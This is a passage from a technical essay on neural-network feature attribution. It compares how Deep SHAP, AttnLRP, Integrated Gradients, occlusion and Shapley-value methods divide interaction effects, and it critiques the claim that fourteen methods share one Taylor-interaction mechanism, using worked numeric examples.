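In the last layer's game, h1 and h2 are separate players, so the game includes the case where h1 is present and h2 is absent. This case would require x1 to be both 1 and 0, so no masked input produces it, and the Shapley value of the whole function never uses it.

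The same failure can occur even when no variable feeds two hidden units. In the product x1·x2·x3, for example, whichever variable the network multiplies last receives half of the score.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge the limit in a remark before their proofs. They left the layer-wise methods out of their numerical check because the formulas mainly explain the propagation rules. Their summary table still lists the one-layer formulas beside those for IG and the Shapley value, so x_i means a network input in some rows and a hidden variable in others.

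### Reading Deep SHAP scores as Shapley values

Deep SHAP gives an approximation whose error is usually unknown. Lundberg and Lee call it a "compositional approximation" and label its last step a linear approximation. Applied papers are sometimes less careful. For example, *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) states that DeepLIFT's contributions, computed in a similar way, may be interpreted as Shapley values.

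Adding up the scores will not reveal the error, because Deep SHAP satisfies completeness. But it violates consistency, one of the axioms that single out the Shapley value. If the network computes x1²·x2 by squaring x1 and then multiplying by x2, Deep SHAP gives (1/2, 1/2) instead of the (3/4, 1/4) it gives for the earlier network. Both networks compute the same function, so each variable has the same effect in every combination, and consistency requires its score to be the same in both. So neither Shapley's theorem nor Lundberg and Lee's version of it justifies these scores.

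*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classes DeepLIFT's results as biased estimates of Shapley values for a given baseline. This bias comes from the layer-wise rules, so more computing time does not reduce it, whereas KernelSHAP's sampling error shrinks as the sample grows.

Lundberg and Lee's original version used the average input as its single baseline, which Chen and colleagues show is wrong for nonlinear models. For x² at x = 3, baselines of 0 and 2 give scores of 9 and 5, which average 7, while the average baseline of 1 gives 8. Chen and colleagues' version averages the scores instead. This fixes the baseline problem, but each score still comes from the layer-wise rule.

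Chen and colleagues report that Deep SHAP is an order of magnitude faster than methods that only query the model, and does well in tests that hide features in order of their scores. These tests show that the ranking is useful, which is often all a user needs, but they don't measure how far the scores are from the exact Shapley values. When the exact values matter, a sensible check is to run KernelSHAP with a large sample on a few inputs and compare the two sets of scores.

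This check is unavailable in one of the settings for which Chen and colleagues recommend Deep SHAP. A bank's loan model may use a credit score produced by another company's private model. Deep SHAP can pass attribution scores from one institution to the next without either revealing its model, whereas KernelSHAP has to query the combined system. If income is an input to both the credit score and the bank's own model, it is in the same position as x1 in the example above, where Deep SHAP was off by half of the correct value.

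### Products of activations in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply activations by each other, so a layer-wise rule has to decide how to split each product's score between its factors. An attention layer outputs A·V, which gives every word a weighted average of the "value" vectors V from the other words. A softmax function turns products of "query" and "key" vectors, Q and K, into the attention weights A, which are positive and add up to 1.

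Methods commonly divide the score for A·V in one of two ways. CP-LRP treats A as a constant and passes the whole score to V. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) identifies this with an older "signal-take-all" rule for recurrent networks. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists a newer method, DAVE, that also holds A fixed. AttnLRP gives half the score to A and half to V, then continues through the softmax to Q and K.

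With a zero baseline, a single product of two factors is a pure interaction effect. AttnLRP splits it equally between the factors, which matches the Shapley value for that one multiplication, while CP-LRP assigns all of it to one factor. CP-LRP therefore gives a word no credit for directing attention to another word, even when that is the only reason the word matters.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's scores for x1·x2·x3 again depend on the order of multiplication, because the method divides each product's score equally between its two factors. At (2,3,4), where the product is 24, x3 receives 12 if the network multiplies it last and 6 if it multiplies x2 and x3 first. The paper reports the same problem in two small networks trained on handwritten digits. The networks used attention without softmax and differed only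 in the order of the multiplications, yet their scores were not fully correlated.

In ordinary attention, the softmax between the two products prevents this regrouping, so the experiment does not show how large the effect is in a standard language model. AttnLRP approximates the softmax by its slope at the current input, and the resulting rule does not preserve the total score. For example, if all the values entering the softmax are equal, the scores the rule passes back add up to zero, regardless of the total it received.

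You and colleagues then compared both methods with leave-one-out scores (another name for Occlusion-1), using the language model BERT and two sets of reviews. CP-LRP agreed more closely with these scores, mainly because of the middle and late layers, but AttnLRP does better in tests that insert or delete words in order of their scores. Leave-one-out gives every factor in a product the whole interaction effect, so it is not a neutral standard for dividing products. In the three-variable example, it gives each variable 24, which no rule whose scores must add up to 24 can match.

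*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which defines a rule for each elementary tensor operation instead of each type of layer. It therefore works on any architecture built from those operations without new rules. This saves programming effort, but if the rule for multiplication splits scores equally, the resulting scores will still depend on the order in which the software multiplies.

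## The argument that fourteen methods share one mechanism

Each method so far has a formula that divides effects among variables, although some of the formulas need qualifications. Deng, Zou and colleagues take these formulas as evidence that the methods "actually share the same core mechanism", a claim they make in the journal version of their paper, *Unifying Fourteen Post-Hoc Attribution Methods With Taylor Interactions* (2024).

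The argument developed over four years. The first version of *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, from August 2020, expressed several popular methods as Taylor expansions and found that only Integrated Gradients (IG) had three desired properties. The version that Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) presented at the AAAI conference assessed seven methods against the principles of low approximation error, correct contribution assignment and unbiased baseline selection. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) applied the same principles to fourteen methods. A later paper has no principle about baselines and has two about contribution assignment instead of one.

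### The four steps

The argument has four steps.

1. A network's output is the baseline output, plus the independent effects of single variables, plus the interaction effects of larger sets.
2. Each of the fourteen methods gives variable i a weighted sum of these effects:

   a_i = Σ_j w_{i,j}·H({j}) + Σ_{|S|>1} w_{i,S}·H(S).

3. The methods therefore share a mechanism and differ only in their weights.
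4. The weights show which methods are faithful to the network.

Step 1 holds for every function, because the dividends always add up to the output. It says nothing specific about neural networks.

Step 2 is harder to assess, because the effects in the formula are not the same for all fourteen methods.

| Methods | Effects that the formula divides |
|---|---|
| Shapley value, Occlusion-1, Occlusion-patch, Prediction Difference | Dividends of the whole network |
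| Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients | Taylor terms of the whole network, expanded at the baseline |
| Gradient×Input, LRP-ε | First-order Taylor terms, expanded at the input |
| Grad-CAM | Terms of a linear stand-in for the network |
| LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor, DeepLIFT Rescale, DeepLIFT RevealCancel, Deep SHAP | Taylor terms of a single neuron |

Only the six methods in the first two rows divide effects of the whole network measured from the baseline. Gradient×Input does so too on smooth networks if we replace its published weights with the degrees κ_i. The other seven share only the notation, because the symbols in their formulas stand for different quantities.

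The paper's overview figure mistakenly shows Occlusion-1 assigning each variable in a pair half of their interaction effect, and the Shapley value assigning each variable all of it. Theorems 3 and 9 correctly state the reverse.

### Why every linear rule fits the formula

Even if step 2 held without qualification for all fourteen methods, step 3 would not follow, because bad rules fit the formula as easily as good ones.

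Take any rule that computes a variable's score as a fixed weighted sum of the outputs on masked inputs:

a_i = Σ_T c_{i,T}·v(T).

Each output v(T) is the sum of the dividends of T's subsets, so H(S) appears in it whenever T contains S. Collecting these appearances gives

a_i = Σ_S w_{i,S}·H(S), with w_{i,S} = Σ_{T⊇S} c_{i,T}.

The derivation places no condition on the numbers c_{i,T}. They could come from a theory of fair division or from a pair of dice.

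The naive rule that Gevaert and Saeys discuss is a good test of step 2. It averages the earnings of all coalitions that include a player. For variable 2 of the running example, it gives a weight of one half to each of the three nonzero effects: the 2 units of variable 1, the 3 units of variable 3 and the 6 units of the pair {1,2}. Variable 2 is thus credited with half of what variables 1 and 3 do on their own. Nobody would recommend this rule, but it satisfies step 2 exactly. So does a rule that computes the Shapley values correctly and then gives each variable its neighbour's score.

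The dividends form a basis for games in the linear-algebra sense, meaning that every game can be built from them in exactly one way. Other bases exist, and the most obvious is the masked outputs. One could therefore equally say that the Shapley value and occlusion share the mechanism of weighting masked outputs, but few people would find that informative.

*GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026), a single-author preprint, proves a similar result for a broader class of rules, those whose scores are linear in the model and continuous. Continuity means that small changes to the model cause only small changes in the scores. Under such a rule, each variable's score is an integral, which is a weighted sum of measured contributions, possibly over infinitely many items. The proof uses the Riesz representation theorem, which guarantees such a form for every continuous linear way of turning functions into numbers.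 Since every linear and continuous rule must have this form, finding it in a particular rule shows only that the rule is linear and continuous, though Fanale presents the form's necessity as a strength.

A method can be a weighted sum of dividends, as the Shapley value is, and still produce scores that don't add up to the full effect. The preprint's own method is an example. It combines Shapley weights with gradients along a path. In its simplest setting, where the model is multilinear and all coalitions count equally apart from the Shapley weights, it gives each member of a d-variable interaction 1/d² of the effect, so the d members together receive only 1/d of it. For 2·x1 + 6·x1·x2 + 3·x3 at (1,1,1), the scores are 3.5, 1.5 and 3, which add up to 8 instead of 11 because the method loses half of every pairwise effect.

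The formula with fixed weights excludes nonlinear rules. Fanale points out that standard Grad-CAM is one, because its last step replaces negative scores with zero. If a location scores 3 in one model and −2 in another before that step, it scores 1 in the sum of the two models, and the last step leaves that score at 1. Applied to each model separately, the step gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Deng and colleagues avoid the problem by analysing the scores before the last step.

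Deng and colleagues also believe that a system covering more methods is more likely to capture what is essential, and by their count earlier unifications covered only six, five and four. This argument would be reasonable if the system could easily have failed to fit the methods, but a form that fits every linear rule gains no support from fitting fourteen of them.

The word "mechanism" is also a problem. Deng and colleagues describe each method as mathematically equivalent to a flowchart that first expands the network into Taylor terms and then allocates them. This equivalence concerns the numbers the methods produce, and different procedures can produce related numbers. Occlusion-1, for example, runs the network twice and subtracts one output from the other, without computing or allocating any Taylor terms.

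### What the dividend form is good for

The dividends do have an advantage over the masked outputs as a basis, because they turn the axioms into simple conditions on the weights. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn translate each axiom. For rules that use only the game, the null-variable axiom means that a variable gets no weight on the effect of a set that excludes it. Completeness means that the weights on each effect add up to 1, and symmetry means that the members of a set get equal weights.

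This makes it possible to count how much freedom each axiom leaves. The counts below are for linear rules that ignore the baseline output.

| Conditions on the rule | Free weights, 3 variables | Free weights, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | 21 | 10,230 |
| and null variable | 12 | 5,120 |
| and completeness | 5 | 4,097 |
| and symmetry | 0 | 0 |

The form in step 2 corresponds to the first row, and everything that distinguishes the Shapley value from random attribution comes from the rows below it.

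The form also predicts how far two methods will disagree. Subtracting the Shapley weights from those of Occlusion-1 shows that a variable's two scores differ by

Σ_{S∋i} (1 − 1/|S|)·H(S).

In the running example, this is 3 for variables 1 and 2 and 0 for variable 3. A large gap between the two scores therefore shows that the variable takes part in interactions, but a small gap may only mean that positive and negative effects cancel. This is a practical benefit of writing the methods in one notation, whether or not they share a mechanism.

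### Weights chosen after the fact

The objection is stronger if the weights may change from one model to the next, because any scores then fit the formula as long as at least one effect is nonzero. In the running example, dividing the arbitrary scores 1, 100 and −90 by the pair's effect of 6 gives weights of 1/6, 50/3 and −15, which reproduce the scores exactly. A different model would need different weights, but the formula alone doesn't require the weights to stay the same.

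Deng and colleagues define each weight as the amount of an effect credited to a variable, divided by the whole effect. For the Shapley value this ratio is always 1/|S|, which is a fixed rule, but for IG it varies from model to model. Only their formula for separate Taylor terms gives IG a fixed rule.

The claim that methods "differ only in their weights" therefore means little unless we specify what the weights can depend on. The claim is false for IG if the weights can depend only on the set of variables, and true of any list of numbers if they can depend on the model and input without restriction. The interesting version falls between these two and requires the weights to follow a rule that someone can write down before seeing the model.

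### The reply: rules fixed in advance

A rule of that kind can identify a method completely, as in the two uniqueness results from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn described earlier. The Shapley value is the only linear method that divides every pure interaction equally (their Proposition 1, taken from older work in game theory). On analytic functions, IG is the only method that divides interactions according to exponents, given linearity and the continuity condition (their Corollary 3).

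Lundstrom and Razaviyayn allow the weights to depend on the input and on the form of the pure interaction, so a rule may treat x1·x2 and x1²·x2 differently. Linearity then fixes the scores for every combination of the two, so nobody can adjust the weights afterwards to get a preferred score. Suppose a rule gives x1 half of x1·x2 and two thirds of x1²·x2 at (1,1). For 3·x1·x2 + 6·x1²·x2, it must then give x1 a score of 3·(1/2) + 6·(2/3) = 5.5.

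Corollary 3 follows from a more general result, their Theorem 3, whose proof has three steps.

1. Cut off the model's Taylor series at some degree. What remains is a finite sum of products of powers, each with a coefficient.
2. By linearity, the method's scores for this sum are the same weighted sum of its scores for the individual products.
3. Raise the degree of the cut-off. By the continuity condition, the scores approach those for the full model.

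Two methods that give the same attributions for every product of powers must therefore agree on every model whose series converges. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that, for such models, deciding how to attribute an output reduces to deciding how to attribute a single product of powers. This simplifies the problem, because people can form opinions about how to attribute x1²·x2 that they could not form about a network with a million parameters.

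The reply answers the charge that the whole programme is empty, because describing a method by how it divides effects is informative when the description is a fixed rule. Methods with different rules are then different methods. But this supports a different conclusion from step 3. The uniqueness theorems identify each method by its rule, so the descriptions are informative in the respects in which the methods differ, not in what they share.

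The theorems also do not show that any rule is right, so someone must still choose between equal division and division by exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn draw the same conclusion, and call on researchers to specify their goals and contexts when they develop or apply a method.

### Which methods each framework covers

The two frameworks also differ in scope. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider only methods whose scores depend on the function a model computes, not on how the model computes it. Besides Grad-CAM, they leave out SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, because it too has no baseline input. They leave out LRP and deconvolutional networks because these do not aim at completeness, so some other principle governs the size of their scores.

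The paper mentions two ways of adapting such methods but pursues neither. One is to subtract the scores at the baseline from the scores at the input, and the other is to multiply all the scores by a constant so that they add up correctly. The second seems unattractive in the running example. Gradient×Input gives 14, 6 and 3, a total of 23. Multiplying by 11/23 corrects the total to 11 and gives about 6.7, 2.9 and 1.4. Variable 3 adds exactly 3 units whatever the others do, but its score falls from 3 to 1.4 because the method overcounted elsewhere.

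Deng and colleagues include Grad-CAM and four kinds of LRP-style rule, if we count Deep Taylor and LRP-αβ separately from LRP-ε and DeepLIFT Rescale. As the earlier table shows, they fit these methods in by changing what the formula describes, which is a linear stand-in in Grad-CAM's case and one neuron for most of the layer-wise rules. The narrower framework covers fewer methods, but its results mean the same kind of thing for each. For a user who wants to compare two sets of scores for the same photograph, this consistency is more useful than a longer list of methods.

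### The numerical check

The numerical check mentioned earlier compared the formulas with actual scores on two kinds of model, both trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. One was a quadratic model, a weighted sum of pixel values and of products of two pixel values, and the other was a three-layer network with sigmoid activations. Deng and colleagues computed each method's scores in the usual way, a*, and again from the formula, a. The error is the length of the difference between the two lists of scores as a percentage of the length of a*, averaged over images:

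E = average of ‖a − a*‖ / ‖a*‖ × 100%.

| Method | Quadratic model | Sigmoid network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion-1 | 0 | 2.46% |
| Occlusion with 2×2 patches | 0 | 2.36% |
| Prediction Difference | 0 | 2.69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.12% | 0.82% |
| Expected Gradients | 0.16% | 0.90% |
| Shapley value | 0 | 1.18% |

The test used only the Taylor terms of total degree one and two. A quadratic model has no others, so its errors are zero. The small nonzero errors for IG and Expected Gradients come from replacing an integral with a finite sum.

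On the sigmoid network, the errors measure how much the omitted terms matter, which depends on how far the input is from the baseline. For example, for a single sigmoid with input x and a baseline of 0, the terms of degree one and two predict a rise in the output of x/4.

| Distance from the baseline | Actual rise | Predicted rise | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.125 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.5 | 31% |
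| 4 | 0.482 | 1 | 107% |

The test used noisy copies of the inputs as baselines, so one would expect errors of 2% or 3% if the noise changed the neurons' activations only slightly.

The weights also plausibly explain the larger errors for the three occlusion methods. Occlusion counts an omitted three-way interaction three times, whereas IG and the Shapley value count it once in total.

A more basic limit is that the experiment cannot show that the methods share a mechanism. The formulas for occlusion, IG and the Shapley value are identities, so wherever the series converges they must match the methods' scores, apart from omitted terms and rounding. A close match confirms that the algebra and the code are right, but the formula for a senseless rule would match that rule's scores equally well.

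The test also left out the layer-wise rules and Grad-CAM, which make up half of the fourteen methods. The seven tested methods are those that depend only on the function the network computes, and the case for the formulas was already strongest for them. Deng and colleagues avoided ReLU networks because their sudden changes of slope could cause large measurement errors.

### Three principles of faithfulness

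Step 4 turns the weights into a verdict on each method. Deng and colleagues propose three principles that a faithful method should follow.

- **Low approximation error.** The method should take account of almost all Taylor terms of the network and leave only a negligible remainder.
- **No credit to unrelated variables.** An independent effect should go only to its own variable, and an interaction effect only to the members of its set.
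- **Complete allocation.** The amounts that the method credits from each effect should add up to exactly that effect.

They apply these to the fourteen methods with the following results.

| Methods | Low approximation error | No credit to unrelated variables | Complete allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, Shapley value, DeepLIFT Rescale, DeepLIFT RevealCancel, Deep SHAP | yes | yes | yes |
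| Gradient×Input, Grad-CAM, LRP-ε | no | yes | yes |
| Occlusion-1, Prediction Difference | yes | yes | no |
| LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor | yes | no | yes |
| Occlusion-patch | yes | no | no |

Six of the fourteen methods satisfy all three principles, and eight fail at least one. The theorems support the count of eight: three methods fail each principle, for nine failures in total, but two of those are by the same method, Occlusion-patch. The SJTU XAI Lab, the authors' group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives the number of failing methods as seven on its project page for the journal version.

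Some of the entries are questionable under the paper's own definitions. A method that ignores a Taylor term allocates none of it, so it violates complete allocation as well as low approximation error. Yet the paper lists Gradient×Input, Grad-CAM and LRP-ε as satisfying complete allocation. Gradient×Input needs a different correction from the other two, because it overcounts the terms measured from the baseline instead of ignoring them. It should therefore satisfy low approximation error but violate complete allocation, like Occlusion-1, and so still fail overall.

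The passes for layer-wise methods apply to one neuron at a time, and a whole network can break a principle that each of its neurons obeys. Take a network that computes

y = x1 + (x1·x2)·x3 − x1·(x2·x3),

multiplying the variables in brackets first. The two products cancel, so y is always equal to x1, and x2 and x3 never affect it. At (1,1,1) with a zero baseline, Deep SHAP with exact Shapley values at every multiplication gives x3 one half of the first product and takes away one quarter of the second. Variable 3 ends up with 1/4, and variable 1 with 3/4 instead of 1. No engineer would build this network on purpose, but a trained network may well contain parts that nearly cancel.

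### What the principles leave open

For rules that depend only on the game, the second and third principles are the null-variable axiom and completeness applied to one effect at a time. They leave 4,097 free weights for a model of ten variables, as counted earlier. None of the principles corresponds to symmetry.

Rules that no one would accept can therefore pass. One such rule gives every interaction effect to the lowest-numbered variable in the set, which in a photograph might be the pixel nearest the top left corner. This rule includes all effects, credits no unrelated variable and allocates every effect completely. In the running example, its scores are 8, 0 and 3, which add up to 11. Another rule could give variable 1 three times the pair's effect and variable 2 minus twice that effect. It also passes, because its scores of 20, −12 and 3 meet the same conditions and add up to 11.

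The principles don't constrain the baseline either. If a user sets the baseline equal to the input, every effect and every score is zero, and all three principles hold even though the explanation gives no information. The AAAI version had a principle against biased baselines, which could have covered such cases. Its removal matters because the size of the effects depends on the baseline.

In 2020, IG was the only method examined that had all three desired properties. In the later paper, it ties for first place with five others. The number of methods grew over those years, but the lists of principles also diverged. The weighted-sum form stayed the same in substance, so the principles, not the form, must determine which methods pass.

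Requiring complete allocation also assumes that the user wants to divide the total change in output among the variables. Occlusion-1 instead measures the effect of resetting one variable, so it should not be called unfaithful just because its scores add up to 17. Deng and colleagues partly concede this, writing that passing the three tests does not make a method ideal, that there are many other ways to evaluate methods, and that suitability depends on the task.

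### Infidelity and bounding boxes

To see whether the principles predict anything, Deng and colleagues compared them with two existing measures of quality. One is infidelity, which tests how well the scores predict the effect of disturbing the input. For a disturbance p, subtracted from the input x, it is

INFD = average of [ Σ p_i·a_i − (f(x) − f(x − p)) ]².

Infidelity compares the fall in output that the scores predict with the actual fall when the input is disturbed, so lower values are better. In this test, the disturbances removed square regions from MNIST images. The models were a fully connected network and a convolutional network, each with three layers and sigmoid activations. Methods that follow all three principles usually had lower infidelity.

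How much this shows depends on the choice of disturbances. In the running example, we can compute infidelity either by removing one variable at a time or by removing each of the seven possible sets of variables once.

| Method | One variable at a time | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 | 0 | 10.3 |
| Shapley value | 6 | 5.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Gradient×Input | 12 | 51.4 |

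When the test removes one variable at a time, Occlusion-1 scores perfectly by definition, although it fails the third principle. When the test uses all seven sets, Occlusion-1 falls behind the Shapley value and IG, because it counts the pair's effect twice for every set that contains both variables. Removing large regions therefore tends to favour methods that satisfy completeness, while removing single pixels favours occlusion. Infidelity and the principles agree partly because both penalise overcounting.

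The other measure, bounding-box accuracy, uses boxes that human annotators drew around the object in each photograph. For a box of m pixels, the accuracy is the fraction of the m highest-scoring pixels that lie inside it. Deng and colleagues used two image classifiers, VGG-16 and VGG-19, on photographs from the ImageNet collection. They kept only photographs in which the box covers less than 33% of the image, because the larger the box, the more randomly chosen pixels would fall inside it. Methods that follow all three principles did "a bit better on average".

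A method does well on this measure when its scores match human expectations. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, a faithful method should give the grass high scores and would therefore do badly on the test. Deng and colleagues also note that human intuition about where the object is need not match what the network uses. A method that does well on either measure does not necessarily allocate interaction effects faithfully.

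The comparisons also rest on few independent cases. In the paper's table, six methods follow all three principles, seven follow two, and only Occlusion-patch follows one. Several of the six are closely related. Expected Gradients averages IG over baselines, Rescale treats a single neuron as IG does, and Deep SHAP in its usual implementation is Rescale for most layers. If one of them does well on a task, the others probably will too, whether or not the principles are the reason.

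## Other unifying frameworks and the choice of how to remove a variable

Other researchers besides Deng and colleagues have proposed common accounts of attribution methods. They group many of the same methods by the simple model they fit, by the slopes they use inside the network, or by the way they remove variables. Each grouping accounts for the interaction effects differently.

### Fitting a simpler model

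In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee group six methods (LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and three older methods built on the Shapley value) as additive models, which sum a constant and one number for each variable present. Any list of numbers fits this form, so their argument depends on three properties that they say only the Shapley value has: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. An additive model has no term for a pair of variables, so these properties must determine how each interaction effect is divided between variables.

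The three properties in Lundberg and Lee's theorem don't quite determine the Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample that adds the variables in one fixed order and credits each with the change it causes. For x1·x2·x3 at (1,1,1), with a zero baseline, variable 3 is added last and gets credit for the whole output of 1, whereas the Shapley value would give each variable one third. The rule still has all three properties. In particular, its scores sum to the total change in output, and a variable's score cannot fall if its effect grows in every combination. Lundberg and Lee had dropped symmetry as redundant, but their theorem needs it.

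Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, also start from a simple model, but their account covers gradient methods. They argue that eight methods fit a linear model to the network near the input. The methods differ in their neighbourhood (the set of altered inputs used for the fit) and their loss (the measure of error). Gradient methods fit the linear model to the network's slopes, while masking methods fit it to the network's outputs. In the running example every input equals 1, so each coefficient of the fitted model is also a score.

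| Method | Neighbourhood | Matches | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Inputs very close to (1,1,1) | Slopes | 14, 6, 3 |
| SmoothGrad | (1,1,1) plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.5 | Slopes | 14, 7.5, 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | The line from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1) | Slopes | 6, 2, 3 |
| KernelSHAP | Masked inputs, with the Shapley weights | Outputs | 5, 3, 3 |

All four fits attribute 3 units to variable 3. They divide the term 6·x1²·x2 differently because they sample it at different points, and whatever a linear model cannot reproduce remains as error.

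Occlusion fits this scheme less well. Han and colleagues pair it with squared error and with inputs that keep a single variable. On the running example, that fit gives the independent effects, (2, 0, 3), instead of occlusion's scores, (8, 6, 3). The linear model gives occlusion's scores only if it matches the drop in output when one variable is removed from the full input. The proof therefore uses a loss function chosen for occlusion.

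The paper also proves a "no free lunch" theorem. If a linear explanation fits a nonlinear model well in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the distance between the model and the closest linear model. For example, the coefficients 14, 6 and 3 are accurate for tiny changes around (1,1,1), but when variable 1 returns to its baseline value, they predict a drop of 14 and the actual drop is 8. So a user should choose the neighbourhood first.

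To choose among methods, Han and colleagues propose that an explanation should recover the model exactly whenever the model is as simple as the explanation. This is a reasonable sanity check, but a linear model has no interaction effects, so passing the check with linear explanations is no evidence that a method divides interaction effects well.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a harsher conclusion about explanations of a single point. If the model is a deep network or a random forest, a user can deduce nothing tangible about the decision function from the scores alone without assurance that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. A user who can also query the model can test whether the scores stay similar around the input, but outside auditors often lack that access.

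### Changing the slopes inside a network

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, group four methods by the slopes they use: Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, LRP-ε and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. The chain rule computes the slope of a network's output by multiplying the weights and the activation slopes along each path from an input to the output, then adding up the paths. LRP-ε and DeepLIFT follow the same procedure with a different number in place of each activation's slope σ′(z):

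- LRP-ε uses σ(z)/z.
- DeepLIFT uses (σ(z) − σ(z̄))/(z − z̄), where z̄ is the neuron's weighted sum at the baseline.

The score is this result multiplied by the input's distance from the baseline. With a zero baseline, the two methods agree if the network has no biases and every activation function outputs zero when its input is zero.

The formulas also show where a method will give poor results. For a sigmoid at z = 0.01, the slope is 0.25 but σ(z)/z is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful scores on sigmoid and softplus networks, and they suspect such large ratios are the reason.

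In this framework, the substituted slopes include interaction effects, which no longer appear separately. The inputs to a neuron interact because its activation function is curved. DeepLIFT replaces the curve with a straight line, which divides the neuron's change among its inputs in proportion to what each adds to the weighted sum.

A product of two activations has no such substitute. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2). At (2,1), with a zero baseline, the output rises from 0 to 1, but their version of DeepLIFT gives each variable a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2. They also found that DeepLIFT diverged from Integrated Gradients on a recurrent network that multiplies activations, though it had approximated Integrated Gradients well elsewhere.

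### Separating the game from its division

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods by three choices: how to remove variables, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results. Five of the methods illustrate the range of these choices.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set to zero | One prediction | Remove one variable |
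| LIME for images | Set to default values | One prediction | Fit an additive model |
| SHAP | Sample from the data | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Sample from the data | Loss over a dataset | Remove one variable |
| RISE | Set to zero | One prediction | Average output when the variable is kept |

The choices are independent, so Covert and colleagues could combine them into more than 60 new methods. Gradient methods fall outside the framework because an infinitesimal change does not remove a variable.

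The first two choices, removal and behaviour, determine a game, which is a function of the kept variables. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a shorter paper on the same framework, points out that every removal-based method implicitly uses such a function. These two choices therefore fix the size of every interaction effect, and the summary only divides the effects among the variables. The allocation weights in the fourteen-method argument belong to the summary, so two methods with identical weights can still give different scores if their games differ.

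If RISE, a method for images, keeps each variable with probability one half, it scores variables by the naive rule that gave 6.5, 5.5 and 5.5 in the running example. This rule makes no sense as a way to divide the output, but it works better as a ranking. Subtracting 4, the average of all eight outputs, from each score and doubling the result gives 5, 3 and 3, which here are the Shapley values. Every score includes this average, so it does not affect a heatmap that only shows which pixels matter most.

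*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) makes the role of interactions explicit. Functional ANOVA, a statistical technique, splits a function into a constant, a part for each variable, a part for each pair, and so on. The paper proves that these parts, evaluated at the input, are the dividends of the corresponding game. If the baseline is fixed and the Taylor series is exact, they also equal the sums of Taylor terms that Deng and colleagues use.

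A user of this framework chooses how to remove variables and how much of the higher-order effects to include. For a single variable, the second choice has three options, which are the earlier conventions under new names: a *pure* effect (the variable is added first), a *partial* effect (the Shapley value) and a *full* effect (the variable is added last). The same three options apply to groups of variables and to interactions. The framework also covers global explanations, where the game measures the variance of the output or the model's loss across a dataset.

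Comparing the three effects can reveal interactions that are not visible from any one of them alone. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" lowered the score on its own, so its pure effect was negative, but it raised the score in combination with "bad" and "enjoyable", so its partial and full effects were positive. In a model of California house prices, income had almost no pure effect on the variance of the output but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude.

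The next table shows which of seven common methods each framework includes. "Partly" means that the framework describes the method only in part.

| Method | Additive model | Changed slopes | Removal | Local linear fit | Functional ANOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | yes | no | yes | yes | partly |
| Shapley value | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Occlusion-1 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient×Input | no | yes | no | yes | partly |
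| Integrated Gradients | no | yes | no | yes | partly |
| LRP-ε | yes | yes | no | no | partly |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | yes | yes | no | no | partly |

No framework fully covers all seven methods. Integrated Gradients is at once an average slope, a local linear fit and a division of Taylor terms, so it is hard to see why any one of these should count as its mechanism.

### Three ways to remove a variable

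The frameworks of Covert and Fumagalli bring out a choice that the running example has kept fixed. There are three common ways to define the output when only the variables in S are known:

- **Fixed baseline.** The absent variables take their baseline values, so v(S) = f(x_S).
- **Marginal sampling.** The user draws the absent variables from the data without regard to the values kept, and averages the outputs.
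- **Conditional sampling.** The user averages the output over cases that share the kept values, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

An example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows how much this choice matters. The model computes x1·x2, and the input is (1,1). In the data, both variables are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half.

| Removal | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Interaction effect | Shapley scores |
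|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Marginal, absent variables drawn together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Marginal, each variable drawn separately | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | (3/8, 3/8) |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1/2 | (1/4, 1/4) |

The model, the input and the division rule are the same in every row, but the interaction effect ranges from 1 to −1/2. Conditional sampling and the first kind of marginal sampling give identical scores, although their interaction effects have opposite signs. The two variables are complementary under marginal sampling but redundant under conditional sampling, because knowing that one variable is 1 then reveals that the other is too.

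### A copied variable

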